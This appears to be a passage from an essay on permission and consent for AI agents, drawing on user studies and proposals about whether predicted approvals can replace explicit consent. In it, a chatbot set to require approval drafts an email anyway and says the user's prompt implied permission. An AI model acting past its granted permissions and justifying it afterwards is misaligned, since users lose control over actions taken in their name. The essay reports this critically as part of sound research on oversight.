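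Wu and colleagues' participants answered every question in one session of about 18 minutes, so the consistency of their answers doesn't show how stable their preferences are over months. But participants became more cautious when the tool asked for unnecessary data. The share who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%, which suggests that an agent's mistakes can change what users are willing to allow.

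Users also need a way to change a permission directly. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users alter or withdraw a permission, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Another two learned from users' approvals and refusals but gave users no way to prevent or undo the resulting changes, so one careless click could affect every later decision. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that withdrawing an approval may also invalidate a message already waiting to be sent. The agent therefore has to check permission when it acts as well as when it plans.

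### Whether a prediction can replace consent

Correctly predicting that a user would approve an action is different from getting the user's approval. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation from the user or a designated reviewer. They also argue that information in an agent's context can inform a decision without giving the agent any authority. A record of the user's past choices could likewise be treated as evidence of what the user wants rather than as permission to act.

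The distinction matters most when the evidence comes from other people. If the agent shares a user's bank details because similar users shared theirs, the user hasn't agreed to anything, even if the agent guessed their preference correctly. When a user has no history, Wu and colleagues' predictor relies on facts such as the user's age and education, which are a weak basis for claiming consent.

One reply is that a user can consent to the prediction system itself. Someone who turns on automatic decisions for film preferences and calendar entries has accepted some mistakes in return for fewer interruptions. But that consent is meaningful only if the user knows roughly how often the system is wrong, which decisions it covers and how to turn it off. Michael and Roesner found a case that didn't meet these conditions. They had set the Claude chatbot to require approval, but it created an email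 draft without it. When they asked why, it replied that their prompt had implied permission. The only other settings were "always allow" and "blocked", so they couldn't stop it from inferring permission without blocking the tool entirely.

Predicted refusals are less of a problem than predicted approvals, because an agent doesn't need consent to hold back. If the agent reports what it blocked, the user can correct a wrong prediction. An agent could therefore act more readily on predicted refusals, except where failing to act would do harm.

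Predictions can also help the user write better rules. Yan suggests that after several approvals of messages to the same person, the agent could propose a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for new recipients. The user would give explicit consent to a rule narrower than "allow all messages". But a tired user may approve the rule as carelessly as any single request, and the mistake would apply to every later message that the rule covers.
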